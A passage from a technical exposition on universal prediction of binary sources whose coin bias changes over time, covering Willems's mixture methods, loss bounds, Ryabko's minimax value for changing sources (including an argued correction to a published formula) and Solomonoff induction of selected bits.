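For the string 001, W_1(1) = 1/2 after the first 0. After the second 0, the value for the segment that began at time 1 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16, and the value for the segment that began at time 2 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. After the 1, the values for starting times 1, 2 and 3 are 3/128, 2/128 and 7/128. Their sum is 12/128, which matches the sum over the four patterns computed separately. Dividing by 5/16, the probability of 00, gives a forecast of 0.3 for a 1 after two zeros. The plain Krichevsky-Trofimov rule gives 1/6. The mixture's forecast is higher because it allows for the next symbol coming from a new coin.

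This version, the linear method, stores T numbers after T symbols. The version with the uninterrupted rule, the quadratic method, needs more because its probability of a change depends on how many changes there have been. Patterns with the same latest change but different counts can no longer be merged, so the forecaster must store one number for each combination of starting time and count. That makes about T²/2 numbers, which is 499,501 instead of 1,000 for 1,000 symbols, and about 500 billion for a million symbols.

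### Parameter cost and location cost

The loss of either method has two parts, one from not knowing when the source changes and one from not knowing its parameters. The mixture loses at most −log2 of the true pattern's weight relative to the predictor that restarts at the right times. That predictor loses at most (1/2) log2 d + 1 bits on a segment of length d, by the Krichevsky-Trofimov bound, and these losses add up over the segments.

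For J changes there are J + 1 segments, whose lengths add up to T. Since the logarithm is concave, the sum is largest when they are equally long, so

parameter cost ≤ (J + 1) × [ (1/2) log2(T/(J + 1)) + 1 ]

For a fixed number of changes, each additional segment adds about (1/2) log2 T bits.

In the quadratic method, the location cost is the log loss of the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule on a sequence with J changes among T − 1 opportunities. By the same bound, this is at most (1/2) log2 T + 1 bits more than the log loss of the best coin, which is at most T h(J/T). The entropy term is at most J log2(T/J) + J log2 e, where log2 e is about 1.44. Hence

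location cost (quadratic) ≤ J log2(T/J) + J log2 e + (1/2) log2 T + 1

Each change adds about log2 T bits to the loss. The remaining (1/2) log2 T bits are added once, even if nothing changes, because the forecaster does not know how many changes to expect. On a coin that keeps the same bias for 1,000 tosses, both methods lose up to 5.8 bits more than the plain Krichevsky-Trofimov rule.

In the linear method the rule starts again after each change, so it pays its own learning cost in every segment:

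location cost (linear) ≤ J × [ (3/2) log2(T/J) + log2 e + 1 ] + (1/2) log2 T + 1

The 3/2 comes from two factors in the weight of a segment. For a segment to end after d symbols, there must be no change at the first d − 1 opportunities. This has probability close to 1/√(πd), which adds about (1/2) log2 d bits. The change must then come at the next opportunity, which has probability 1/(2d) and adds log2 d + 1 bits.

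This amounts to a prior over segment lengths. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) generalises it to the run-length model, which draws the lengths between switches independently from any chosen distribution, and points out that this suits data whose switches come in clusters. Willems's linear method gives lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 the probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 5/128, and for large d the probability of length d falls as d^(−3/2).

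A slower decline reduces the loss on long segments. If the probability of a change d symbols into a segment is ε/d instead of (1/2)/d, each change adds about (1 + ε) log2 d bits, plus a constant that grows as ε shrinks. A segment of 300 symbols adds 12.5 bits with ε = 0.1 and 14.2 with ε = 1/2. The extra half-logarithm therefore comes from Willems's choice of prior, not from storing one number per starting time. Shamir and Merhav (1999), in *Low-complexity sequential lossless coding for piecewise-stationary memoryless sources*, improved on his weighting with a predictor that asymptotically reaches the lowest possible loss, while its work per symbol grows only linearly.

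### Three changes in a thousand symbols, and in a million

For Willems's example, with T = 1,000 and J = 3, the location bound is 35.45 bits for the quadratic method and 51.02 bits for the linear one. The parameter bound is 19.9 bits for both, so the totals are 55.4 and 71.0 bits, or 0.055 and 0.071 bits per symbol. Ignoring the changes added 0.37 bits per symbol.

The bounds are somewhat loose. Multiplying out the change probabilities for the true pattern gives tighter limits of 34.8 and 44.4 bits on what the methods lose by not knowing the change times. The actual losses are lower still, because patterns that misplace a change by a symbol or two also forecast well and add to the mixture's probability.

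The extra loss from not knowing where a change occurs comes from a delay in adapting to it. When the bias drops from 0.9 to 0.0 at symbol 301, the linear method gives a segment beginning there only 1/600 of the weight of the old one, a handicap of 9.2 bits. The old segment loses about 3.3 bits on each 0, so the new segment overtakes it after four symbols. The change from 0.5 to 0.2 at symbol 601 is harder to detect. The handicap is 8.6 bits, but the better forecast gains at most 0.28 bits per symbol on average, and the gain shrinks as the old segment's counts absorb the new symbols. The new segment also loses weight while it learns its bias and during its first few symbols, when the restarted rule gives another change a high probability. If 1s arrive in the expected proportion, it takes about 75 symbols to overtake the old segment. In both cases the forecaster loses roughly as many bits as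 the new segment must gain to overtake the old one. A small change takes longer to detect than a large one, but the forecaster loses fewer bits per symbol in the meantime.

With three changes in a million symbols, the location bounds rise to 70.3 and 100.9 bits and the parameter bound to 39.9 bits. The sequence is a thousand times longer, but the totals only double, to 110 and 141 bits, or 0.00011 and 0.00014 bits per symbol.

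### What no predictor can avoid

Merhav (1993), in *On the minimum description length principle for sources with piecewise constant parameters*, had already proved that a forecaster must lose about

(1/2) log2 T bits for each unknown bias, plus log2 T bits for each change

when the number of changes is finite. The result covers every code that a receiver can unambiguously decode, and so every predictor. For four biases and three changes in 1,000 symbols the formula gives 49.8 bits, although it describes the leading terms for long sequences and is not an exact bound at that length. Merhav also showed that a predictor that does not know T in advance can attain it. Willems's quadratic method matches the cost per change, and its linear method may pay up to (3/2) log2 T for the location.

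The two logarithms differ because a forecaster can estimate the two unknowns from the data with different precision. The forecaster can distinguish only about √T values of a bias, as with a single coin. But moving a change by a few symbols alters the probability of the data by a factor that does not shrink as T grows. The forecaster can therefore distinguish on the order of T positions, and specifying one of them takes about log2 T bits.

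Merhav's theorem holds for almost every combination of biases and almost every set of change times. Some exceptions are inevitable, since a forecaster that happens to assume a change at symbol 301 will do better on sources that change there. *Hierarchical Universal Coding* (Feder and Merhav, 1998) gives a short argument that limits these exceptions. For a mixture over a class of sources with any prior w, and any other predictor ρ, let g(θ) be the expected number of bits by which ρ beats the mixture on source θ.

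1. By Jensen's inequality, 2^g(θ) is at most the expected value, under θ, of the probability ρ gives to the data divided by the probability the mixture gives to them.
2. Averaging this ratio over θ with the prior w is the same as averaging it over data from the mixture. The mixture's probability then cancels, and what remains is the sum of ρ's probabilities over all strings, which is 1.
3. So the average of 2^g(θ) is at most 1, and the sources on which ρ gains b bits or more have a total prior probability of at most 2^(−b).

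Another predictor can therefore beat the mixture by ten bits or more on only a small share of sources, less than one in a thousand when weighted by the prior. A mixture that spreads its weight evenly over biases and change times loses about the amount in Merhav's formula on most sources, so no other predictor can do much better on most of them.

Willems's predictor mixes over biases within each pattern and then over patterns, a two-level structure that Feder and Merhav study. They prove that if the active class can be reliably identified from the data, the least possible loss is the loss from learning within the class plus −log2 of the class's weight. For changing coins, this is the loss from learning the biases plus the loss from locating the changes. The condition holds only approximately here, because a change can usually be located only to within a few symbols.

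The lower bound assumes that every segment has a new bias. If old biases return, the forecaster can reuse what it has learned. *Universal lossless coding for sources with repeating statistics* (Shamir and Costello, 2004) shows that the minimum loss is then about (1/2) log2 d bits for each distinct bias, plus log2 m bits for each change, plus log2 s bits each time one of the s biases recurs, where d is the average total time the source spends at each bias and m is the average segment length. For a million symbols with 1,000 changes among four coins, learning the bias afresh in every segment would add about 5,000 bits of loss. Learning the four biases once adds 36 bits, and identifying which one recurs at each change adds about 2,000 more. This reduction disappears if there are many more distinct biases than symbols in a typical segment. The loss from locating the changes stays at about 10,000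 bits either way, because the forecaster cannot tell from recurring biases when the next change will come.

### The same costs under squared error

These costs are not peculiar to log loss. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, consider noisy numbers whose mean jumps J times, and score a forecaster by its total squared error in predicting the current mean. They prove that the worst-case total is at least a constant times

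σ² (J + 1) log(T/(J + 1))

where σ measures the size of the noise. Locating the changes and estimating the new means each contribute a term of this order. For the location, they show that a forecaster who seldom raises false alarms needs about (σ²/Δ²) log T observations to react to a jump of size Δ. It loses Δ² on each of them, so Δ cancels and the loss is about σ² log T whatever the size of the jump.

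The predictor of Gafni and colleagues looks for changes explicitly, whereas Willems's mixes over them. It forecasts with the average of the data since its last restart. At every step it compares the averages before and after each possible split of those data, and it restarts if the difference exceeds a threshold that rises slowly with time. If it misses a change, the old symbols stay in its average and can make the next change harder to detect. Gafni and colleagues prove that with their threshold this contamination stays small, because a change can go undetected for long only if the evidence for it is weak. The predictor therefore need not detect every change. In simulations with five changes, averaged over 5,000 runs, its total error grew in proportion to log T, matching the growth rate in their upper bound.

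The upper bound is of order (J + 1) log T, slightly above the lower bound, and Gafni and colleagues leave open whether a forecaster who knows neither T nor J can close the gap. Willems's quadratic method closes it for binary data. His bound on log loss has T/J inside the logarithm, and it also bounds squared error, because the squared difference between two probabilities of a 1 is at most 0.35 times the divergence between them in bits. Going from squared error to log loss needs more care. Gafni and colleagues note that the two behave alike only while the true probability stays away from 0 and 1, and the second segment of Willems's example violates this condition.

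### How many changes are few enough

Write f for J/T, the number of changes per symbol up to time T. Dividing Willems's bounds by T leaves, apart from terms that vanish as T grows,

(3/2) f log2(1/f) + 2.44 f for the quadratic method

2 f log2(1/f) + 3.44 f for the linear method

Both go to 0 when f does. The average loss therefore vanishes on every source whose changes become rare, even if there are infinitely many changes and the forecaster cannot predict any of them. The table gives the bounds for several lengths, with the parameter and location terms added together.

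| Symbols T | Changes J | Quadratic method, bits per symbol | Linear method, bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.00011 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0030 |

In the last two rows, the number of changes is the square root of the sequence length. The total loss still grows, from about 17,000 to 224,000 bits for the quadratic method, but more slowly than the length.

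If the changes stop altogether, even the plain Krichevsky-Trofimov rule eventually recovers, because the final segment outweighs everything before it. If the changes continue, however rarely, restarting becomes essential. Suppose the bias alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, and each segment is twice as long as the one before. The first 1,048,575 symbols then contain only 19 changes. Each new segment is about as long as all the earlier ones combined, so the plain rule's average loss stays near half a bit per symbol forever. The bound for the quadratic method is about 514 bits in total, or 0.0005 bits per symbol, and the per-symbol bound continues to fall as the sequence grows.

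The average loss does not vanish at a common rate on all sources with f tending to 0, because f can shrink arbitrarily slowly. Limiting the number of changes, for example to at most √T by every time T, restores a common rate. Later algorithms achieve the same asymptotic loss with less computation. When the number of changes is bounded, the algorithm in Shamir and Costello (2000), *Asymptotically optimal low-complexity sequential lossless coding for piecewise-stationary memoryless sources*, reaches the lower bound with a fixed amount of computation per symbol.

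If f tends to a positive limit, the bounds also tend to positive limits. In Willems's example, the source changes three times per thousand symbols, and the quadratic method's bound tends to 0.045 bits per symbol. Daniil Ryabko includes sources that keep changing at such a rate among those for which no predictor's average loss can vanish.

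## A source that changes at a steady rate

In 2016 Daniil Ryabko used piecewise i.i.d. sources that keep changing at a steady rate as an example of a class with a positive V.

Each member of his class has a list of change times and a bias for each segment between them. The biases can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and the change times are arbitrary except that their long-run rate may not exceed α:

lim sup of (number of changes before time n)/n ≤ α

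We call this class C_α. Changes may come in bursts with long gaps, because only the long-run rate matters. The change times are part of the source, so the loss compares the predictor with a forecaster who knows every change time and every bias in advance.

V is positive even if the forecaster knows when the changes occur. Let α = 0.1, and let the source change after every tenth symbol, with each segment either all 0s or all 1s. At the start of each segment, an adversary picks the symbol to which the forecaster gave the lower probability. That probability is at most 1/2, so the forecaster loses at least 1 bit on the first symbol of each segment, or at least 0.1 bits per symbol in the long run. The same construction with an average segment length of 1/α gives V ≥ α.

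### Flips at unknown times

The loss is larger when the predictor does not know the change times. A segment with bias 0 is a run of 0s and a segment with bias 1 is a run of 1s, so C_α contains every fixed sequence that flips between 0 and 1 at a long-run rate of at most α. About 2^465 strings of 1,000 symbols have exactly 100 flips, so a predictor can give only a small fraction of them a probability much above 2^(−465). This suggests that a loss of about 0.47 bits per symbol is unavoidable at α = 0.1, which is roughly h(0.1).

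A proof that V ≥ h(α) for every α up to 1/2 runs as follows.

1. Draw a sequence at random. Its first symbol is a fair coin toss, and each later symbol differs from the one before it with probability α, independently of everything else. By the law of large numbers, the share of flips tends to α with probability 1, so the sequence belongs to C_α.
2. Nobody can predict the flips better than by giving each one probability α, which costs h(α) bits per symbol on average. Every predictor ρ therefore has an expected log loss of at least n h(α) bits after n symbols. For a fixed sequence all of this counts as loss.
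3. Replace ρ by an equal mixture of ρ and the predictor that always says one half. On every sequence the mixture loses at most 1 bit more than ρ in total, so its long-run average loss is no higher. It also loses at most n + 1 bits in n symbols, so its average loss never exceeds 2.
4. For quantities with a common upper bound, Fatou's lemma states that the average of the lim sup is at least the lim sup of the averages. The lim sup of the mixture's average loss, averaged over the random sequences, is therefore at least h(α). Some sequence in C_α must then have a long-run average loss of at least h(α).

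The proof needs the mixture in step 3 for its cap of 2. Without the cap, the expected loss at each n might come from a few sequences with very large losses, and these sequences might differ from one n to the next, so that no single sequence kept a large average loss.

A predictor can also keep its loss to at most h(α) bits per symbol on any fixed sequence that flips at a rate of at most α. If it always assigns probability α to a flip, it loses log2(1/α) bits on each flip and log2(1/(1−α)) bits on each repeat, which averages at most h(α) bits per symbol. A lower bound above h(α) must therefore use segments in which the coin really is random.

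### What a mixture over change patterns achieves

Willems's quadratic method, which mixes over every pattern of changes, gives an upper bound on V. Adding the bounds on its location cost and parameter cost, dividing by the sequence length and letting the length grow gives, for α up to 1/2,

V ≤ h(α) + α (1 + (1/2) log2(1/α))

With α = 0.01 and a million symbols, there are 10,000 changes. The bound includes about 80,800 bits for locating them and about 43,200 bits for learning the 10,001 biases. The total is 0.124 bits per symbol, and a longer sequence does not reduce it.

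The method does not use α, so one predictor satisfies the bound for every α. A forecaster who knows α can get the same bound by assigning probability α to a change at every step. This takes less memory because the forecaster stores only one number per possible starting time, as in the linear method.

The bound reaches 1 at α ≈ 0.158. For faster changes, always predicting one half gives a better guarantee, so the upper bound on V is the smaller of 1 and the formula's value.

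Willems's predictor averages over all biases, whereas the general theorem about V concerns mixtures of countably many members of the class. However, Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, proves that for any class and any predictor, some mixture of countably many members loses at most 8 log2 n bits, plus a term of order log log n, more than that predictor on every member. For a million symbols, 8 log2 n is about 160 bits, compared with 124,000 bits in the example.

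### A published value that is too low

Ryabko's 2016 paper gives an exact value for this class:

V = α (1 − (1/2) log2 α)

This equals α (1 + (1/2) log2(1/α)), the part of the upper bound that comes from learning the biases. It does not include h(α), the part that comes from locating the changes. The table compares the value with the two bounds.

| Change rate α | Lower bound h(α) | Upper bound | Published value |
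|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.124 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.735 | 0.266 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The last row is the easiest to check. In a sequence of fair coin tosses, each symbol differs from the one before it with probability 1/2, so almost every such sequence flips at a rate of 1/2 and belongs to the class with α = 1/2. No predictor can average less than 1 bit per symbol on fair coin tosses, so V = 1, and the formula gives 0.75.

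The published value is below h(α) at every rate up to 1/2. The difference is

h(α) − α (1 + (1/2) log2(1/α)) = (1/2) α log2(1/α) + [ (1 − α) log2(1/(1 − α)) − α ]

The bracket is a concave function of α that equals zero at α = 0 and α = 1/2, so it is nonnegative between them. The published value is therefore too low by at least (1/2) α log2(1/α).

The derivation starts from the loss on a single coin, which is about (1/2) log2 n + 1 bits after n tosses, and adds this up over the segments. The 2019 article justifies taking all segments to have length 1/α by Jensen's inequality, which shows that the sum is largest when they are equally long. This is correct for a forecaster who knows the change times and restarts the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule at each one. Ryabko describes Willems's additional loss, compared with such a forecaster, as of order log n. That holds for a fixed number of changes, and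 the loss per symbol then vanishes. In C_α there can be about αn changes by time n, and locating each one adds to the loss, so the total grows in proportion to n.

Even when the change times are known, the formula gives only an upper bound on the loss. Suppose the coin changes after every second symbol and the forecaster knows this. If the forecaster assigns probability 8/17 to each of the pairs 00 and 11, and 1/34 to each of 01 and 10, the loss is at most log2(17/8), or about 1.09 bits, per pair whatever the coin's bias. That is 0.54 bits per symbol, compared with 0.75 from the formula.

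The 2019 article and Ryabko's book both repeat the value. The article states that all its logarithms are to base 2, so a difference in units cannot explain the gap. No exact formula for V at rates between 0 and 1/2 seems to have been published. The error does not affect Ryabko's broader claims, because V is positive for this class and his theorem about mixtures does not depend on V's size.

### The value when changes are rare

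For small α, a random source with noisy segments can bring the two bounds closer together. The source changes once in each block of m = 1/α symbols, at a uniformly random position, and draws each new bias uniformly between 0 and 1. For the same reasons as in Merhav's lower bound, the data provide roughly log2 m bits about the position of each change and (1/2) log2 m bits about each new bias, less a constant number of bits.

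A predictor's average loss over the random choice of source is at least the number of bits of information the data contain about which source was chosen. The capacity bound rests on the same fact. Steps 3 and 4 of the earlier proof turn this bound on the average into a bound for a single source, so V is at least (3/2) α log2(1/α) minus some multiple of α. This is an outline, and a full proof would have to control the rare cases in which two successive biases are nearly equal or two changes nearly coincide.

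The result agrees with a bound in the coding literature. For general piecewise stationary sources, Shamir and Costello give a minimum of (1/2) log2 m bits for each unknown parameter in each segment and log2 m bits for each unknown change time, where m is the average segment length. A changing coin has one parameter per segment, so the minimum is also (3/2) log2 m bits per change.

The upper bound is at most (3/2) α log2(1/α) + 2.44 α, so the leading terms match. When changes are very rare, V is therefore close to (3/2) α log2(1/α). At α = 0.001 this approximation gives 0.015, which is between the 0.011 and 0.017 in the table. The published value has the leading term (1/2) α log2(1/α), a third of the correct one.

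All these lower bounds come from choosing a source at random and bounding the loss of a forecaster who knows the distribution it was drawn from but not which source was drawn. The highest lower bound this method can give is the maximin value of the class. Ryabko leaves open whether the maximin value equals V for every class. For C_α, both equal 1 when α is 1/2 or more, and their ratio tends to 1 as α goes to 0. For α between 0 and 1/2, the bounds do not determine whether the two are equal.

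V measures loss on the worst sources in the class, and a predictor can do far better on particular ones. Take any predictor ρ and any source μ in C_α, such as the sequence that alternates between ten 0s and ten 1s forever. An equal mixture of ρ and μ loses at most 1 bit in total on μ and at most 1 bit more than ρ on any other source. The mixture's long-run average loss is therefore zero on μ and no higher than that of ρ on any other source. So when V is positive, every predictor can be improved on. When V = 0, a predictor that attains it cannot be improved on in the long run on any source in the class.

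### Random changes and arbitrary changes

The random sequence in the proof that V ≥ h(α) comes from a stationary Markov chain, so one can judge the same forecasts against either the chain or the realised sequence.

Suppose α = 0.1 and the chain produces 1,000 symbols. A forecaster who knows the chain gives each flip probability 0.1 and has a log loss of about 469 bits. As with the sequences whose share of 1s tends to 1/3, all 469 bits are unavoidable randomness if the chain counts as the source, and all are loss if the realised sequence does. (Writing 1 for a flip and 0 for a repeat turns one example into the other.)

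Every predictor has a long-run average log loss of at least h(α) on almost every sequence that the chain produces. For the chain μ and any predictor ρ, the expected value of ρ(x_1…x_n)/μ(x_1…x_n) under μ is at most 1, so this ratio exceeds n² with probability at most 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the ratio exceeds n² only finitely many times. From some time on, the total log loss of ρ is therefore at least that of μ minus 2 log2 n bits. Since the log loss of μ tends to h(α) per symbol, the long-run average log loss of ρ is at least h(α).

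A forecaster who knows that the flips are random but does not know their probability can apply the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule to the sequence of flips and repeats. Over 1,000 symbols, this adds at most 6 bits to the loss of a forecaster who knows the probability. The class of all such chains has V = 0, whereas the class of all sequences that flip at a rate of at most α has V = h(α).

Coins with other biases behave similarly. If a source switches coins with probability α at each step and draws each new bias from a fixed distribution, the process is stationary, and Boris Ryabko's mixture of Markov predictors has vanishing average loss on it. The mixture still loses at a positive rate relative to a forecaster who knows the actual change times and biases, because it has to keep learning about those times and biases from the data.

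Treating the changes as random makes the loss smaller only if the assumed law is right. Suppose flips come at a rate of 0.19 in some long stretches and 0.01 in others, and the two kinds of stretch take up equal time, so the overall rate is 0.1. A forecaster who knows the rate in each stretch has an average log loss of 0.391 bits per symbol. One who gives every flip probability 0.1 has a log loss of 0.469 bits, which is 0.078 higher. This second forecaster's loss is the same on every sequence with that overall rate, whatever the pattern of flips, so it does not depend on any assumed law of change.

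### Segments with long memory

Ryabko's definition allows segments from any class S, not only from coins. With Markov chains of a fixed order k, the argument for the upper bound still works, but each segment has up to 2^k biases to learn. When the average segment is at least 2^k symbols long, the bound becomes

h(α) + α [ k + 2^k ( (1/2) log2(1/(2^k α)) + 1 ) ]

The k bits cover the first k symbols of each segment. With one change per thousand symbols, the bound is 0.017 for coins, 0.023 for chains of order 1, 0.050 for order 3, 0.128 for order 5 and 0.527 for order 8. From order 10 on, there are more contexts than symbols in an average segment, and the forecaster has no guarantee better than 1.

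Ryabko points out that a class S with V = 0 does not guarantee a useful bound once the source starts to change. His example is the class of all finite-memory processes, with no limit on memory length. A forecaster can eventually learn any process in this class, but the time needed has no common limit, so a source that changes at a steady rate may change again before the forecaster has learned the current process.

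For example, suppose every segment has 1,000 symbols. In each segment, the source repeats a random string of 1,000 symbols from a random starting point, like the repeating processes that ruled out a common rate for stationary sources. This is a Markov chain of order 1,000, but each segment ends before the string starts to repeat. As before, every predictor's log loss averages at least 1,000 bits per segment, while a forecaster who knows the strings and only has to find the starting points loses at most 10. Every predictor therefore loses at least 0.99 bits per symbol more than this forecaster, however long the sequence.

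The memory can be shorter than the segment. The chance that a random string of 1,000 symbols, read as a circle, contains the same stretch of 30 symbols twice is less than one in a thousand. For nearly all strings, then, the last 30 symbols determine the next one, and a chain of order 30 can repeat the string. Restricting the example to such strings leaves the loss at about 0.99.

V can reach 1 if the segments grow. When each segment is twice as long as the one before it and repeats a random string of its own length, the number of bits needed to find the starting points becomes negligible compared with the number of symbols. Any predictor's loss, averaged over the random choice of strings, then tends to at least 1 bit per symbol, and the argument with Fatou's lemma gives V = 1. Such a source changes only about 20 times in its first million symbols.

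This also limits one of Ryabko's suggested remedies, letting the change rate go to 0. The remedy works for coins no matter how slowly the rate falls, but it fails for processes of unlimited memory unless the changes stop altogether, because each new segment can be as long as needed without ever repeating itself. If memory is limited, V is again 0 when the change rate goes to 0, because the forecaster has a fixed number of biases to learn after each change. Ryabko also suggests restricting how the source chooses its successive distributions, for instance by requiring their average to converge.

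## Sources that are predictable in some respects and arbitrary in others

When someone keeps swapping the coin being tossed, the tosses are predictable between swaps, but the swap times and the new biases are arbitrary. Daniil Ryabko treats this as one case of a broader kind of source, in which a model describes some aspects of the data and the rest are arbitrary. He also describes sources that are predictable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one, as when a model can forecast large price movements but not small ones, and sources that are predictable only after certain events, such as a fall in price or rain. He does not calculate V for particular cases, but it can be calculated exactly for simple examples.

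### A predictable pair and an arbitrary choice within it

The coarse-scale construction divides the alphabet into groups, so every sequence of symbols has a corresponding sequence of groups. The class contains all processes whose group sequence comes from some predictable class, such as the coins, with no restriction on the choice of symbol within a group.

Suppose the symbols a, b, c and d are grouped into the pairs {a, b} and {c, d}. At each step, the flip of a coin with unknown bias p determines the pair, and an opponent chooses a symbol from that pair by any rule. A forecaster who gives each symbol probability 1/4 loses exactly 2 bits per symbol. The best possible guarantee is V = 1.

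To keep the loss down to 1 bit, the forecaster applies the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule to the sequence of pairs and splits each pair's probability equally between its two symbols. The expected log loss over n symbols is then at most

n + n h(p) + (1/2) log2 n + 1

A forecaster who knows the source still has an expected log loss of at least n h(p), because the symbols determine the pairs and the pairs alone have entropy n h(p). The difference is at most n + (1/2) log2 n + 1 bits, or 1,006 bits over 1,000 symbols. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the later coin tosses and uses the choices within pairs to reveal them.

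No predictor can guarantee a loss below 1 bit per symbol, whatever the coin's bias. Given any predictor ρ, suppose the opponent always chooses, from the pair that the coin has picked, the symbol to which ρ gave less probability. That symbol has at most half of the probability ρ gave the pair, so ρ has at least 1 bit of log loss on top of its log loss for the pair. A forecaster who knows the opponent's rule has only the log loss for the pair.

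If the groups have different sizes, V also depends on what the forecaster knows about the coin. With the groups {a} and {b, c}, V is 1 if the forecaster doesn't know the coin's bias, because the coin might always select {b, c}. If the forecaster knows that the coin is fair, the opponent has a choice only half the time, so V is 1/2.

### A rule that applies only after certain events

The other construction uses a fixed set of finite strings that count as events. The symbols that come immediately after a past in this set must form a sequence from a predictable class, and all other symbols are arbitrary.

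If the odd-numbered symbols of a binary sequence are arbitrary and each even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it, V = 1/2. The forecaster achieves this by assigning probability 1/2 to each symbol at odd positions and probability 1 to the repeated symbol at even positions. It cannot do better, because an opponent can force a loss of at least 1 bit at every odd position.

The calculation is harder when the opponent can influence how often the events occur. Suppose that every 1 is followed by a 0 and everything else is arbitrary. Of the 1,024 binary strings of length 10, 144 satisfy this rule. For this class, V is the base-2 logarithm of the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, which is about 0.694.

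Let x ≈ 0.618 be the positive solution of x + x² = 1. At the start and after a 0, the forecaster assigns probability x to a 0 and x² ≈ 0.382 to a 1. After a 1, it assigns probability 1 to a 0. A 0 at the start or after another 0 adds log2(1/x) ≈ 0.694 bits to the loss. A 1 adds twice as much, 1.388 bits, but the 0 after it adds nothing, so the two symbols average 0.694 bits each. On every allowed sequence, the loss after n symbols is at most 0.694(n + 1) bits.

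An opponent can force this loss on any predictor ρ:

1. At the start or after a 0, look at the probability that ρ gives to a 1.
2. If it is at most 0.382, make the next symbol 1, and then 0 as the rule requires. These two symbols cost ρ at least 1.388 bits.
3. Otherwise make the next symbol 0. This costs ρ more than 0.694 bits, because ρ gave it a probability below 0.618.

Either way ρ loses at least 0.694 bits per symbol, so V ≈ 0.694.

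Ryabko recommends modelling the arbitrary part of a source as fair coin tosses. This is optimal for the pairs and the repeated bits, but not for this class. A forecaster who gives each symbol probability one half after every 0 loses a full bit per symbol on 0000…, where the opponent has a free choice at every step. Choosing a 1 leaves the opponent no choice at the next step, so the forecaster should make a 1 less likely than a 0. The optimal forecasts make all allowed strings of the same length nearly equally likely, whereas the fair-coin forecasts make the two options equally likely at each free step.

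V stays the same if the symbol after each 1 is a fresh toss of a coin of unknown bias. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule learns the bias with negligible extra loss per symbol, and the forecaster still gives a 1 probability 0.382 after each 0. A 1 that the opponent chooses still adds a loss of 1.388 bits, and at least one toss still follows it, so V is no higher. V is no lower either, because the coin may land 0 every time, which is the original example.

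Ryabko suggests that Hausdorff dimension, which measures how much of a space a set fills, may help to characterise the classes with a given positive V. It equals V for the sequences in which every 1 is followed by a 0, and for those whose share of 1s tends to 1/3. But the two can differ, for example when sequences alternate, at known times, between arbitrary stretches and stretches of 0s, and the ratio of each stretch's length to the total length before it grows without limit. The average loss is close to 1 bit by the end of each arbitrary stretch, so V = 1, but falls almost to zero by the end of each stretch of 0s. Hausdorff dimension depends on these low points, so it is 0.

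### When the forecaster does not know the rule

So far the forecaster has known which symbols follow a rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether Solomonoff's mixture over all computable processes can identify these symbols without being told. They were motivated by classification, where the forecaster sees an image and then predicts its label. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable process generates the images, but Solomonoff's guarantee covers only computable processes.

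They proved that the mixture does learn such rules. If a program either predicts the next bit or abstains at each step, and its predictions are always right on a given sequence, then the probability that the mixture gives to the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions where the program predicts. In the case of repeated bits, the mixture learns the even bits although the odd bits may be arbitrary.

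The result requires a normalised mixture, whose probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1. The unnormalised mixture leaves some probability for the sequence ending, because some programs stop producing output. Lattimore and colleagues showed that, on some sequences where each even bit repeats the bit before it, the unnormalised mixture's probability for the even bits does not tend to 1.

A predictor that follows the rule where it applies and assigns probability one half elsewhere is computable, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds this predictor's by at most a constant. On repeated bits, the mixture's loss after n symbols is at most n/2 bits plus a constant. This does not bound the loss on the even bits alone, because a gain on the odd bits can offset extra loss there.

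Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that the loss on the even bits can grow without limit. If the error at a position is the probability given to the wrong bit, the errors at even positions have an infinite sum on some sequences of repeated bits. But for any fixed computable rule, the errors in the first N symbols add up to at most a constant times (log N)² (log log N)², so the average error still vanishes. If each error is raised to a fixed power above 1, the sum stays bounded.

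Their bounds grow exponentially with the length of the program for the rule, and it is unknown whether a polynomial bound holds. For classification, they obtain a polynomial bound if the rule runs within a fixed computable time limit. They also note that the sum of errors is bounded for a version of the mixture that takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels. Because this version does not predict the inputs, it cannot offset errors on the labels with gains on the inputs.

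A forecaster who sees only sunrises eventually becomes almost certain that the sun will rise every day forever. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a version of this problem, Laplace's sunrise problem, in which the forecaster also receives an arbitrary extra bit each day. For some sequences of extra bits, the forecast probability of no sunrise tomorrow tends to 0, but so slowly that the sum of these probabilities over all days is infinite. Multiplying the forecasts for all future days then gives probability 0 that the sun always rises. No program can produce such a sequence of extra bits, and every computable random process has probability 0 of producing one.

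Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the mixture also learns rules that give only a probability for the selected bits, such as "after a 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3". *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that it does for a variant of the mixture with access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The question remains open for the ordinary mixture.

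### An opponent who chooses between two known coins

In the examples with pairs and with rules, the opponent chooses some symbols outright. Suppose instead that the opponent can only choose which of two coins to toss. One coin lands 1 with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. The forecaster knows both biases but not which coin comes next. A forecaster who knows the opponent's rule has a log loss of h(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits per toss, and the best guarantee without that knowledge is 1 bit, so

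V = 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.531

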